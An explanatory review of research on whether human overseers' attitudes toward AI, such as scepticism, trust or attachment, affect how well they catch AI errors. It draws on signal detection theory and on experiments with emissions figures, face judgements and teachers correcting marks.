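# Do Human Overseers' Hostility or Affection Toward AI Make Their Oversight Worse?

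## What is good oversight of AI, and how are feelings about AI measured?

Human oversight of AI means having people check what an AI system produces and giving them the power to correct or stop it. The European Union's AI Act requires it for systems it classes as high-risk, and organisations in many fields rely on it as a safeguard, sometimes the last one. Some overseers dislike or fear AI, some are enthusiastic about it, and some grow fond of the particular system they oversee. Such feelings might make their checking worse, or a little hostility might improve it. Testing either idea requires a definition of good checking and a way to measure the feelings, neither of which is straightforward.

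*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) bases its definition of oversight on monitoring and intervening. It uses the reading of head scans as an example. An AI tool looks for acute bleeding in CT images, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of haemorrhage. Emergency clinicians use it to make quick decisions, and a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses. Suppose the tool rates a scan as clear, but the radiologist sees a faint bright patch that it did not highlight. She has to notice that the tool may be wrong (monitoring) and then act, for example by correcting the report or calling the patient back (intervening).

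A radiologist may notice that an AI tool has misread a scan and still let its verdict stand, because she doubts herself or because overruling it means an argument. A count of her overrides would not distinguish this from failing to notice the error. She can also overrule a correct reading, which may send a healthy patient for treatment. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how far it reduces harm, and they warn that overseers can introduce new errors. The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), cautions that adding a human to a decision process does not by itself ensure better outcomes.

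### What an overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions. She needs causal power, a real means of changing the outcome. She needs epistemic access, which is enough knowledge of the situation to recognize a risk and know what would avert it. She needs self-control, the ability to decide on a course of action and follow it through, which people lose when they are severely sleep-deprived or so bored that their minds wander. And she needs fitting intentions, meaning that she wants to reduce the risk. Specialists at a 2025 seminar on human oversight adopted the same four conditions, as Langer, Dachselt and colleagues report in *Challenges of Human Oversight*.

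Feelings about AI don't affect causal power, since the override button works equally well for an enthusiast and a sceptic. The other three conditions, epistemic access, self-control and intentions, look vulnerable. Sterz and colleagues don't discuss liking or disliking AI, but they list motivation, exhaustion and automation bias (roughly, relying on the machine instead of checking) as influences on these three conditions and not on causal power. Feelings could plausibly influence them too. For example, a reviewer who is fond of a system may stop gathering the information that would expose its mistakes, and a frightened one may find it hard to keep her attention on the case in front of her.

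Hostility could most plainly damage oversight through the overseer's intentions. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist who oversees a university admissions system and deliberately overwrites high rankings for applicants of colour. This person may understand the system perfectly and still be a bad overseer. The same would be true of a reviewer who wants AI to fail and rejects sound outputs to make it look bad. Sterz and colleagues also mention workers in badly designed jobs who override outputs to feel needed, without ill will toward anyone.

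### Seeing errors and being ready to flag them

If radiologists who dislike AI catch more of the tool's mistakes than their colleagues do, they may be better at spotting mistakes, or they may simply overrule the tool more often, whether it is right or wrong. The number of caught errors isn't enough to tell which.

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes signal detection theory as a framework for people who look for errors in AI output. Engineers and psychologists developed the theory in the 1950s, in part to describe how people pick out faint radar blips from noise. The theory starts from four possible outcomes.

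| | The AI output is wrong | The AI output is right |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer flags it** | Hit | False flag |
| **Reviewer accepts it** | Miss | Correct acceptance |

The hit rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer flags, and the false-flag rate is the share of right outputs that she flags. These terms vary between studies. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) calls missed errors "undercorrection" and false flags "overcorrection". In that study, online workers checked emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports.

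The theory assumes that each output gives the reviewer a strong or weak impression that it is wrong. Wrong outputs tend to give stronger impressions than right ones, but the two overlap, because some errors look fine and some correct answers look odd. The theory models the impressions from right outputs as one bell curve and those from wrong outputs as another, with its peak at a stronger impression. The reviewer's sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. She flags any output whose impression is stronger than a cut-off she sets. Her criterion, c, is the position of that cut-off relative to the midpoint between the peaks.

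Nobody can observe the curves directly, but under the usual assumption that they have the same spread, both numbers follow from the two rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-flag rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-flag rate)]

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A reviewer who flags 59.9% of the wrong outputs and 10.6% of the right ones has z values of 0.25 and −1.25. Subtracting the second from the first gives d′ = 1.5, and half their sum with its sign reversed gives c = +0.5. A positive c means reluctance to flag, a negative c means readiness to flag, and a d′ of zero means that the reviewer does no better than chance at telling wrong outputs from right ones.

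This method works only if someone knows which outputs were wrong. Later tests can usually show whether the AI was wrong about a bleed on a scan. Langer and colleagues also want to apply the method to unfair outputs, but they say this requires first choosing a standard of fairness, because without one nobody can sort the outputs into fair and unfair.

### Three reviewers with the same eye

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, 50 of which are wrong, and three reviewers check them all. Each reviewer has a d′ of 1.5, so they are equally good at telling wrong outputs from right ones. They differ only in their cut-off for flagging an output. A fourth reviewer has a neutral cut-off but a lower d′.

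| Reviewer | d′ | c | Errors caught (of 50) | False flags (of 950) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 1.5 | +0.5 | 30 | 100 |
| Neutral | 1.5 | 0 | 39 | 215 |
| Suspicious | 1.5 | −0.5 | 45 | 381 |
| Neutral, weaker eye | 1.0 | 0 | 35 | 293 |

Counting only caught errors would rank the suspicious reviewer first, since she catches 1.5 times as many as the lenient one. But about nine in ten of her flags are false, and someone has to deal with each of them. Ranking the three reviewers by overall accuracy reverses the order, with the lenient reviewer right on 88% of the outputs and the suspicious one on 61%. Accuracy is no better a measure, though, because a reviewer who accepted everything without looking would score 95%.

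The weaker reviewer's oversight is worse in the strict sense. She catches fewer errors and raises more false flags than the neutral reviewer, who has a d′ of 1.5, so she does worse regardless of which mistake matters more. But she catches more errors than the lenient reviewer, so a study that recorded only catches would rank her above him. If a reviewer with a d′ of 1.5 shifted her criterion to catch 35 errors, as the weaker reviewer does, she would raise only about 151 false flags, roughly half as many.

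Is the suspicious reviewer better than the lenient one, then? It depends on what the mistakes cost. The move from lenient to suspicious raises the hit rate by about 30 percentage points, from 60% to 89%. It raises the false-flag rate by the same amount, from 11% to 40%, because the two cut-offs lie equally far on either side of the midpoint. But the first increase applies to the 5% of outputs that are wrong and the second to the 95% that are right. So the move pays only if

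cost of a miss ÷ cost of a false flag > (1 − error rate) ÷ error rate

which here is 0.95 ÷ 0.05, or 19. The counts agree: about 15 more errors caught, about 281 more false flags. In a search for brain haemorrhages, a missed bleed may well be worth more than 19 unnecessary second looks. For a wrong figure in a large spreadsheet the answer could easily be no.

Moving from lenient to neutral adds about 13 false flags for each extra error caught, and moving from neutral to suspicious adds about 27. The formula gives the average over both steps, and a reviewer might sensibly stop at neutral.

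Whether suspicion is worthwhile depends heavily on the error rate. If half of the outputs are wrong, the threshold is 1, so suspicion is worthwhile whenever a miss is even slightly worse than a false flag. At an error rate of 20%, a miss must be more than 4 times as bad as a false flag, and at 1%, more than 99 times as bad. Laboratory results therefore call for caution, because experimenters need plenty of errors to measure anything. A suspicious attitude that does well when errors are frequent may be a nuisance in a job where the AI is nearly always right.

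Factors other than feelings could also shift a reviewer's criterion. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must file a report after every override may let doubtful outputs through if they expect to have trouble explaining the override. Such a reviewer would appear lenient regardless of how she felt about AI.

### Attitude, mood, liking and attachment

People use "loving" or "hating" AI to describe several different states that researchers have reason to distinguish. An attitude toward AI is lasting and general. Someone who thinks AI is bad for society will probably still think so next month, whichever system they are reviewing. A mood is temporary and need not be about anything in particular. For example, a reviewer can be in a bad mood because of something that happened on the way to work.

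People may like a particular system for reasons that have nothing to do with its accuracy. In their review *Trust in automation*, Lee and See report that dominant users tended to prefer software that used phrases such as "You should definitely do this", while submissive users preferred "Perhaps you should do this". Drawing on older research on people who checked the coding of survey answers, Beck and colleagues raise a related concern that liking a source, or feeling similar to it, can override reasoning about whether the source is correct.

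Attachment goes further than a general attitude toward AI. It is a felt bond with one AI system or robot, and it has its own questionnaires. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) measured attachment with a 15-item scale, attitudes toward AI with a 5-item scale, and dependency with a third questionnaire, which asked about things like withdrawal. A person can be attached to one chatbot and still have a low opinion of the AI industry.

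### Trust and reliance

Trust is willingness to depend on a system when being wrong would have bad consequences. It differs from liking, since a person can trust software they find dull and irritating. It also differs from reliance, which is what a person actually does with the system's output. Lee and See classify trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, using a scheme from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions shape behaviour. Practical obstacles can stop people from acting on their intentions. For example, an operator may trust an automated controller but leave it off because switching it on takes too long.

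Some researchers define trust differently. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, define trust as a willingness to rely on AI, based on the expectation that it will help with one's goals under risk and uncertainty. Trust in this sense is closer to an intention. Lee and See would object that workload and self-confidence also influence what people intend and do, so this definition could lead researchers to attribute those effects to trust. For oversight, it is safest to record both what people say and what they do, as Peters and Scharlau did.

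Lee and See also distinguish two aspects of how well trust fits a system. Calibration is the match between how much a person trusts the system and how capable it is. Resolution is how finely that trust follows differences in capability. A reviewer who trusts a 95%-accurate tool about the right amount, and equally on every scan, is well calibrated but can't pick out the 5% it gets wrong. Resolution is closely related to sensitivity, though Lee and See are mainly concerned with the capability of systems and their parts, not single outputs.

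Automation bias is a failure of reliance that comes up throughout this field. The idea goes back to the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who studied pilots and other users of automated aids in the 1990s. In the definition that Sterz and colleagues quote, people use the machine's output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not step in when its navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Laux and Ruschemeier explain in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable awareness of this bias.

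Automation bias can lower measured d′ as well as shift the criterion, though it is easy to mistake for a criterion shift alone. If the neutral reviewer from earlier, with a d′ of 1.5, checks only a random half of the outputs and accepts the rest unseen, she catches about 19 of the 50 errors and raises about 108 false flags. The formulas then give her a d′ of 0.9 and a criterion of +0.75. She looks both less perceptive and more lenient, although her ability to spot errors in the outputs she checks has not changed. Overseers in a study may therefore have a low d′ because they left outputs unchecked, not because they lack skill.

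Algorithm aversion is the opposite failure, in which people reject or avoid an algorithm even where it does better than the alternative. The term became common after experiments by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues in 2015, in which people avoided algorithms after seeing them err. The behaviour is older than the term. Lee and See cite paper mill operators in the 1980s who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit.

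Neither term refers to a feeling. A tired reviewer with no opinion about AI can show automation bias, and so can one who dislikes AI but is in a hurry to finish.

### Is distrust just a lack of trust?

Lee and See place trust on a single scale and compare it with what the system can do. They call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. Distrust in this sense is always a mistake. A person with very little trust in a worthless system does not distrust it, because her trust is about right.

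Peters and Scharlau favour a different model, which Roy Lewicki and colleagues proposed in 1998 for relations between people in organisations. In this model, trust and distrust are two related dimensions, and a person can be high on both. Distrust is hesitance to rely on someone, and it has its own qualities, such as scepticism, wariness and vigilance. When both are high, people pursue the opportunities a relationship offers and keep watching for the risks. An AI user high on both would work with the system every day and double-check certain outputs.

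That person sounds like a good overseer, but it isn't obvious where she would fall on a single scale of trust. A low score suggests someone who would rather not use the system, a high score suggests someone who would rather not check it, and a middling score could mean almost anything. Distrust might improve sensitivity if it makes overseers more vigilant, but if it only makes them reluctant to accept the system's output, it will just shift the criterion. We would need experiments to find out which happens, because defining distrust can't settle it.

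The two-dimensional view warrants caution. Its supporters expect high trust to go with low distrust in many situations, so the two may be hard to distinguish in practice. People also respond somewhat differently to positively and negatively worded questions, whatever the subject, and this alone can make one underlying feeling look like two. The evidence is also still limited. Peters and Scharlau cite a review of research on appropriate trust in AI in which only 14% of the studies considered distrust.

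### Two questionnaires

Scales for measuring attitudes toward AI also differ in whether they treat those attitudes as one dimension or two. *The General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS)* (Schepman and Rodway, 2022) scores positive and negative attitudes separately. Respondents rate how strongly they agree or disagree with 20 statements. Twelve are favourable, such as "Artificial Intelligence is exciting" and "I would like to use Artificial Intelligence in my own job". Eight are unfavourable, such as "I find Artificial Intelligence sinister" and "Artificial Intelligence might take control of people". The unfavourable statements are reverse-scored, so a higher score on the negative subscale means fewer worries, not more.

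In a sample of 304 British adults, a two-factor model fitted the answers clearly better than a one-factor model. The two factors correlated at only 0.397, which means they shared about 16% of their variance. Many people are therefore both excited and worried about AI, and calling them either friendly or hostile would leave out one of those feelings.

Some of the negative items express dread, some concern spying or unethical companies, and one is about performance: "I think artificially intelligent systems make many errors". A reviewer who expects many errors has a good reason to flag more readily, as the break-even formula shows, but finding AI sinister is not such a reason. The performance item was the one most weakly related to the rest of the negative subscale, with a loading of 0.31 against 0.85 for "sinister". Schepman and Rodway kept it because they regard confidence in a system's performance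 as an important part of people's attitudes. They also found that people who distrust corporations hold more negative attitudes toward AI, so some apparent hostility to AI may be hostility to the companies that own it.

In *Measuring public opinion towards artificial intelligence*, Novotny, Weber and colleagues (2025) built a six-item scale that yields a single score, because they judged existing scales too long, too internally inconsistent or too narrowly focused on negative attitudes. They tested it on 1,001 people in Germany and 3,091 in the United States. A single-factor model fitted the answers very well, and the score predicted whether people accepted various applications of AI. People with more digital competency also tended to score higher, which complicates any comparison between enthusiasts and sceptics because the two groups may differ in skill as well as in feeling.

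A single score is convenient, but it puts people with both strong hopes and strong fears about AI in the middle, next to people who have never given it much thought. This matters here because Beck and colleagues used this scale in the experiment in which sceptics of AI detected its errors more reliably. Participants answered the six questions on a seven-point scale, and the researchers averaged the answers. They waited a week before inviting the same people to what looked like an unrelated job, so that the questions about AI would not be fresh in their minds when they began checking.

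## Do people who dislike AI catch more of its mistakes?

In the emissions-table experiment by Beck and colleagues, people with a low opinion of AI missed fewer of its errors than people with a high one, and they were right more often overall. They also rejected more correct figures, so it isn't obvious that they were better at the job.

### Checking emissions figures

Beck and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for small payments. Of the 3,187 American adults who answered the questionnaire about AI, only 1,230 came back for the checking job a week later. The researchers filled the remaining places with 1,554 people who had never seen the questionnaire. The findings about attitudes therefore rest on fewer than half of the 2,784 people who did the checking.

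Each participant saw ten emissions tables from company reports. Each table came with a sentence such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and the participant had to accept the figure or flag it. (Scope 3 means indirect emissions from things like business travel.) The researchers, not an AI, wrote the figures and planted the kinds of mistakes that language models had made on similar tables. Experts had already worked out the right values. Only the last seven tables counted toward the results, and for those, four of the figures attributed to the AI were wrong and three were right.

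The researchers divided the questionnaire group into quarters, from least to most favourable toward AI. The two less favourable quarters flagged more figures, missed fewer errors, raised more false flags and were more accurate overall. In a regression that adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity, time spent and the experimental conditions, favourable views still predicted lower accuracy and more misses. In the published version, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) call attitudes the strongest predictor of performance, ahead of any demographic factor.

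The 1,554 people who skipped the questionnaire had accuracy and miss rates similar to those of the two quarters of respondents most favourable to AI. Beck and colleagues consider this group typical of Americans who would do such work if nobody asked about their attitudes. If that's right, typical reviewers perform much like people who favour AI, and sceptics are the exception.

The experiment also randomly varied three features of the job. Half of the participants had to type in the right value whenever they flagged a figure, and the extra work made them flag less. They missed more errors but raised fewer false flags. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, but this difference disappeared in the regression. A £0.75 bonus for the most accurate tenth had no meaningful effect, though it was worth more than a third of the £1.95 fee.

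The remaining feature was the AI's first impression. The first three figures were all correct for some participants and all wrong for others. This made no meaningful difference to how people handled the next seven tables, which is surprising because three wrong figures in a row are a good reason to be wary of the fourth. Perhaps too few people noticed the errors, or they judged each table afresh. People's opinions of AI from a week earlier predicted their checking better than the accuracy of those first three figures did.

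Participants caught 82% of misspelt values, such as a number with two digits confused, and about 77% of values from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions, but only 31% of errors that required them to apply the definitions printed at the bottom of the screen. About 79% of participants also rejected a correct figure from BlackBerry's report, apparently because they didn't know that there are two accepted ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity. Disliking AI doesn't give people this knowledge, and a more suspicious reader would presumably be even more likely to reject the figure.

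### How much of this is readiness to flag?

The sceptics may have caught more mistakes and raised more false flags only because they flagged figures more readily. Beck and colleagues' results don't rule this out, because they analysed accuracy, misses and false flags, but not d′ (how well people tell wrong figures from correct ones) and c (how readily they flag). Flagging more readily could also explain why the sceptics were more accurate. Four of the seven scored figures (57%) were wrong, so people who flag readily will often be right.

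The table illustrates the size of the effect by giving the accuracy, at different error rates, of the lenient, neutral and suspicious reviewers from the background section, who all have a d′ of 1.5. The figures are calculated from the model, not taken from any study.

| Share of AI outputs that are wrong | Lenient reviewer | Neutral reviewer | Suspicious reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57% (four in seven) | 73% | 77% | 77% |
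| 50% | 75% | 77% | 75% |
| 20% | 84% | 77% | 66% |
| 5% | 88% | 77% | 61% |

On the mix of items that Beck and colleagues used, the suspicious reviewer scores about four percentage points higher than the lenient one. When 5% of outputs are wrong, she scores about 27 points lower. A hospital might still prefer her, but her lead on the original mix doesn't come from being better at telling correct outputs from wrong ones.

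There is some reason to think the sceptics did more than flag more readily. On the same seven tables, the typing requirement changed how often people flagged but left accuracy unchanged in the regression. If sceptics and enthusiasts had differed only in their readiness to flag, we might have expected them to be equally accurate. This evidence is weak, because the typing requirement may have moved the threshold for flagging less than attitudes did, or moved it over a range where gains and losses in accuracy cancelled out.

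The table also assumes that reviewers keep the same cut-off at every error rate, which real people probably don't. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, describe earlier work by Megan Papesh and Stephen Goldinger in which people compared pairs of faces. Participants missed a quarter of the mismatches when half of the pairs showed two different people, but nearly half of them when only 10% did. A sceptic who works with a very reliable AI might likewise become more lenient over time. She would then raise fewer false flags than the table suggests, but also lose some of her advantage in catching errors.

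### Judging faces with unreliable advice

Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, calculated d′ and c. They showed 295 people 80 faces, half of them photographs of real people and half computer-generated, and asked which were which. Beside each face was a prediction, "real" or "synthetic". Some participants believed the predictions came from an AI, and the rest that they came from humans. In both groups, half of the predictions were wrong.

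Participants agreed with about 30 of the 40 correct predictions and 17 of the 40 wrong ones. They classified 66% of the faces correctly, close to the 67% that people in an earlier study classified correctly without advice. Whether they were told the advice came from a human or a computer made no significant difference to their accuracy or to how often they followed it. In a separate experiment, *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, volunteers' certainty about whether two faces matched also shifted equally toward human and computer labels, although they said they distrusted human ability more.

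After the last face, participants filled in the GAAIS, a questionnaire that scores positive and negative attitudes toward AI separately. Higher scores on its five-point negative subscale mean fewer negative attitudes, and d′ was 0.15 lower for each additional point. The difference was 0.19 among people who received AI advice, while there was no significant relationship among those who received human advice.

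Based on the slope, two people with AI advice who score two points apart on the subscale, one fairly worried about AI and the other fairly relaxed, would differ in d′ by about 0.38. If their d′ values are equally far above and below the group's average of 0.87 and both have a neutral cut-off, the worried person should classify about 70% of the faces correctly and the relaxed person about 63%, a difference that would matter in a real job.

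The positive subscale did not predict how well people did. Among people equally worried about AI, those who found it exciting did no worse than those who found it dull. The finding is therefore about a lack of hostility toward AI rather than affection for it. Someone who is both excited and worried about AI, as many people are, should do about as well as someone who is only worried.

In the study by Pearson and colleagues, d′ measures how much more readily people accepted good advice than bad, which is what we want to know about an overseer. The paper describes d′ as the ability to tell real faces from synthetic ones. But it counted a hit when a participant classified a face correctly beside a correct prediction, and a false alarm when a participant classified a face wrongly beside a wrong prediction. In both cases the participant agreed with the prediction. On average, participants in the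 AI group agreed with 30.5 of 40 correct predictions and 17.9 of 40 wrong ones. These averages give a d′ of about 0.85 and a c of about −0.29, close to the published averages of 0.87 and −0.32.

On this reading, the negative c is a lean toward accepting the advice, though Pearson and colleagues interpret it as a lean toward answering "real". They found no link between attitudes to AI and c, so people with more worries about AI were no more likely to reject its advice overall, but they were better at choosing which advice to reject. This is the best evidence so far that sceptics have a real advantage in judgement, and it doesn't depend on the 50% error rate in the way an accuracy score would.

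Participants filled out the questionnaire after the task, so the task may have shaped their attitudes toward AI. People who were better at spotting synthetic faces would have noticed more of the AI's mistakes, and might then have rated AI more negatively. That would produce the same correlation even if attitudes had no effect on checking. It would also produce it only among people who received AI advice, since watching a human make mistakes is no reason to think worse of AI. The difference between the two groups therefore fits both explanations equally well. The difference may not even be real, because a significant slope in one group and a non-significant slope in the other don't show that the two slopes differ.

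Beck and colleagues avoided this problem by asking participants about AI a week in advance, so they know that the attitude came before the checking. However, they cannot tell whether the sceptics had better judgement or were just readier to object. Pearson and colleagues can separate those two explanations, but they cannot tell cause from effect.

### When the AI is usually right

Pearson and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who viewed the AI favourably got better results. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024) asked 160 Americans to judge whether two photographs showed the same person. Participants judged 40 pairs alone, then 40 more with the verdicts of a face recognition system on screen, knowing that it was right 95% of the time. Before seeing its verdicts, 130 participants said they trusted the system to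 help them and 30 said they did not.

Most people improved with the system's help, and those who trusted it improved more, with a median gain of 10 percentage points against 6.25 for the doubters. But two of the system's 40 verdicts were wrong, and the doubters did better on those two pairs, judging an average of 1.33 correctly against 1.06 for the trusting participants. Without a verdict on screen, both groups had judged such pairs about equally well, with averages of 1.57 and 1.55. Wrong verdicts therefore lowered the trusting participants' average about twice as much as the doubters'.

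The doubters caught more of the AI's mistakes but benefited less from its help. They got about a quarter of a pair more right on the two mistakes, but their overall gain was smaller by about one and a half pairs out of 40. This roughly matches the calculated table's prediction for a reliable AI. The finding about mistakes is tentative because it comes from an exploratory analysis of only 30 doubters, who saw two errors each.

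The trusting group were better overseers if their job was to match faces as well as possible, but worse if it was to catch the system's errors. Neither group reached the 95% that the system would have scored on its own, though fifteen participants got every pair right. Carragher and colleagues suspect that the people who work best with such a system are already good at matching faces and also trust it.

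Their experiment also shows that opinions can change during a task. Of the 30 people who said beforehand that they didn't trust the system to help them, 14 said afterwards that it had helped. Carragher and colleagues had first noticed the link between favourable views and improvement in older data, where the questions came at the end, so this time they asked the questions first. However, they asked about trust in one system for one job, not attitudes toward AI in general.

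Mueller and colleagues tested an even more reliable system, which made no errors on their 160 pairs of faces. They told participants that it had been over 99.9% accurate in similar tests. In one of their experiments, 56 Londoners answered ten questions about their trust in AI. Their trust was unrelated to how accurate they were with the system's help (a correlation of −0.08) and to how much they improved (−0.04). Distrustful participants could only lose accuracy by overruling this system, but they did not visibly do worse. With only 56 people, though, a modest relationship could easily go undetected.

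Earlier studies mentioned in *Adjust for Trust* (2025) also found that people's propensity to trust did not predict how much they relied on an AI's help. Results like these suggest that the effect of attitudes is small or limited to certain tasks.

### Complacency in older research

Psychologists were asking a similar question about cockpits and control rooms long before today's AI. They call it complacency when someone checks an automated system too rarely. In 1993 Indramani Singh, Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman published a questionnaire meant to identify people prone to it. Respondents rate statements such as "I feel safer depositing my money at an ATM than with a human teller". The questionnaire largely measures how much people like and trust machines.

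*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) reports that many studies have since found that scores on this questionnaire correlate with task performance and error detection. It also cites work in which people who trusted a system more monitored it less effectively. A possible explanation comes from eye-tracking studies, in which operators who missed failures had turned to their other tasks and spent less time looking at the part of the screen that showed what the automation was doing.

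This may well be a different problem from the one in Beck and colleagues' experiment. Merritt and colleagues describe a study in which people became complacent about reliable automation when they had several tasks, but not when monitoring was their only task. Beck and colleagues' crowdworkers had one table in front of them and no other task. The link between attitudes and accuracy also remained after adjusting for time spent, so it's hard to attribute it to enthusiasts rushing through the tables, though time on a screen is a crude measure of attention.

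Trust may also be much more reasonable in cockpits and control rooms than it was in the laboratory. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* discusses how operators of systems that fail about once in 10 million hours of use tend to underestimate the chance of an error. But an operator could probably look away from such a system for most of her career without missing a failure.

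Merritt and colleagues thought the 1993 questionnaire was outdated, partly because it asked about specific technologies, some of them obsolete. They wrote ten new statements and tried them on 475 online workers. The answers fell into two groups, one about using automation to lighten a heavy workload and the other about whether automation needs watching. The researchers then described situations with a high workload and asked people how often they would check the machine. Of the two groups, only the statements about watching predicted how often people said they would check, with a correlation of magnitude 0.42. They also predicted this better than the older questionnaire or a measure of general trust in machines.

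That result is suggestive because it separates people's attitudes toward machines from their attitudes toward checking them. Someone can like automation and still believe a person should monitor it. But Merritt and colleagues asked only about imaginary situations. People who say monitoring matters will naturally say they would do a lot of it, and the researchers didn't measure whether they did.

### Do sceptics differ in what they know?

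People who dislike AI may also know more or less about it than enthusiasts do. If knowledge changes how people treat an AI's suggestions, some of the apparent effect of attitudes could be due to knowledge.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly or fully obscured aeroplane belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. Most then saw a correct or incorrect suggestion from an AI or a human analyst and had the chance to change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's background in AI by combining a short quiz with questions about familiarity and experience.

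People with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to change their answer after a suggestion from the AI. They did so 25% of the time, compared with about 20% for people with the least background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn explain this with a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand. In their account, beginners are wary of AI, people who know a little are too impressed by it, and experts know where it goes wrong.

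The survey can't confirm the part about experts. Changing an answer was sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so a low rate of switching could come from good judgement or from stubbornness. The quiz was also so hard that only 25 people got full marks, so the index mostly reflects familiarity and experience.

Still, the curve matters for interpreting the other experiments, because background in AI was also associated with trust in it. If most enthusiasts in a sample of crowdworkers know a little about AI and most sceptics know almost nothing, the enthusiasts would defer to it more, and a researcher who measured only attitudes would attribute the difference to their enthusiasm. Among engineers, the relationship could be reversed, since those who know the most may be both the most favourable toward AI and the least likely to defer to it. Beck and colleagues and Pearson and colleagues adjusted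 their regressions for characteristics such as age and ethnicity, but not for knowledge of AI.

Expertise in the task also makes it hard to tell whether distrust helps people catch errors. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) had 223 dermatologists classify skin lesions as benign or malignant with advice from an AI. The more experienced doctors relied on the AI less, in part because they trusted it less. If such doctors also catch more of its errors, their experience would explain this at least as well as their distrust.

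Research on doctors has not yet shown whether sceptics catch more errors than equally experienced colleagues. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* reviews 45 studies. In four of the five that compared experts' and non-experts' attitudes, the experts trusted AI less or found it less helpful. Two other studies found that experts were less likely to follow incorrect advice. Eleven studies measured what participants thought of AI, or of their own ability, before they used the system. Several found that people with negative views accepted less of its advice, but none tested whether such views affected performance.

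## Why do people who say they distrust AI still let its mistakes stand?

Teachers in Greece were on average unwilling to let AI grade their students. Yet when they reviewed an unfairly low mark, they corrected less of the error if they believed an AI, rather than a colleague, had given the mark. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports this preregistered experiment.

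### Correcting a five out of ten

Each of 1,339 teachers saw one student exercise, in or near their own subject, with a mark of 5 out of 10. Some read that a colleague had given the mark, and others that an AI grading system had. The exercise had five parts, and a list showed which ones the student had got right. The mark was either too harsh, because the student had four parts right and deserved an 8, or too lenient, because the student had one right and deserved a 2. A computer randomly assigned each teacher to one of the four combinations of marker and error. The teachers then entered the mark they thought the work deserved, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair mark, which was 3 points for anyone who kept the 5.

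| Error in the mark | Average gap, colleague label | Average gap, AI label | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5, should be 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient (5, should be 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

After harsh errors, the AI label made the remaining gap 22% larger in a regression that adjusts for factors such as the teacher's age, subject and county. The unadjusted averages differ by 0.20 marks, or about 14%. Either way, the difference is a fraction of a mark, though it could add up over thousands of students.

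The label made no significant difference after lenient errors. This result alone wouldn't show that the direction of the error matters, because the interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh errors. But Goulas and colleagues also analysed both versions together and found that the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and lenient errors.

Teachers were not very good at correcting colleagues either, even though the task required only counting the right answers. On average, they closed 54% of the gap between a harsh mark and the fair one when the harsh mark came from a colleague and 47% when it came from the AI, so most of the shortfall had nothing to do with AI.

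Monash University's announcement, *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, describes the teachers as less likely to correct the AI's mistakes. But the main result is an average distance, so we can't tell from it how many teachers left the 5 unchanged. We also can't separate how well the teachers distinguished wrong marks from correct ones from how readily they flagged any mark, because nobody saw a correct mark.

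Experts don't always defer to an algorithm. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes a field experiment on 19,545 applications to a selective American college. Admissions officers saw an algorithmic score beside each application, produced by one of two similarly accurate models chosen at random. The models often disagreed about the same applicant, but the researchers found little evidence that a more favourable score changed the outcome. The officers may have resisted inaccurate scores, or simply ignored all of them.

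### What the teachers said about AI

At the end of the survey, the Greek teachers answered questions about AI on a scale from −5 to +5. Their answers averaged −1.03 on willingness to let AI grade, −1.33 on whether this was ethically acceptable, and a neutral 0.03 on whether AI can grade fairly. Nearly half used AI tools at least weekly to prepare lessons, but only 16% urged other teachers to adopt them.

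Teachers disagreed a lot. The standard deviations around these averages were about 3 points, so a sizeable minority must have been willing to let AI grade. Goulas and colleagues don't report whether the teachers who most opposed AI grading were the ones who left the harsh marks low, so some of the distrust and much of the deference may have come from different teachers.

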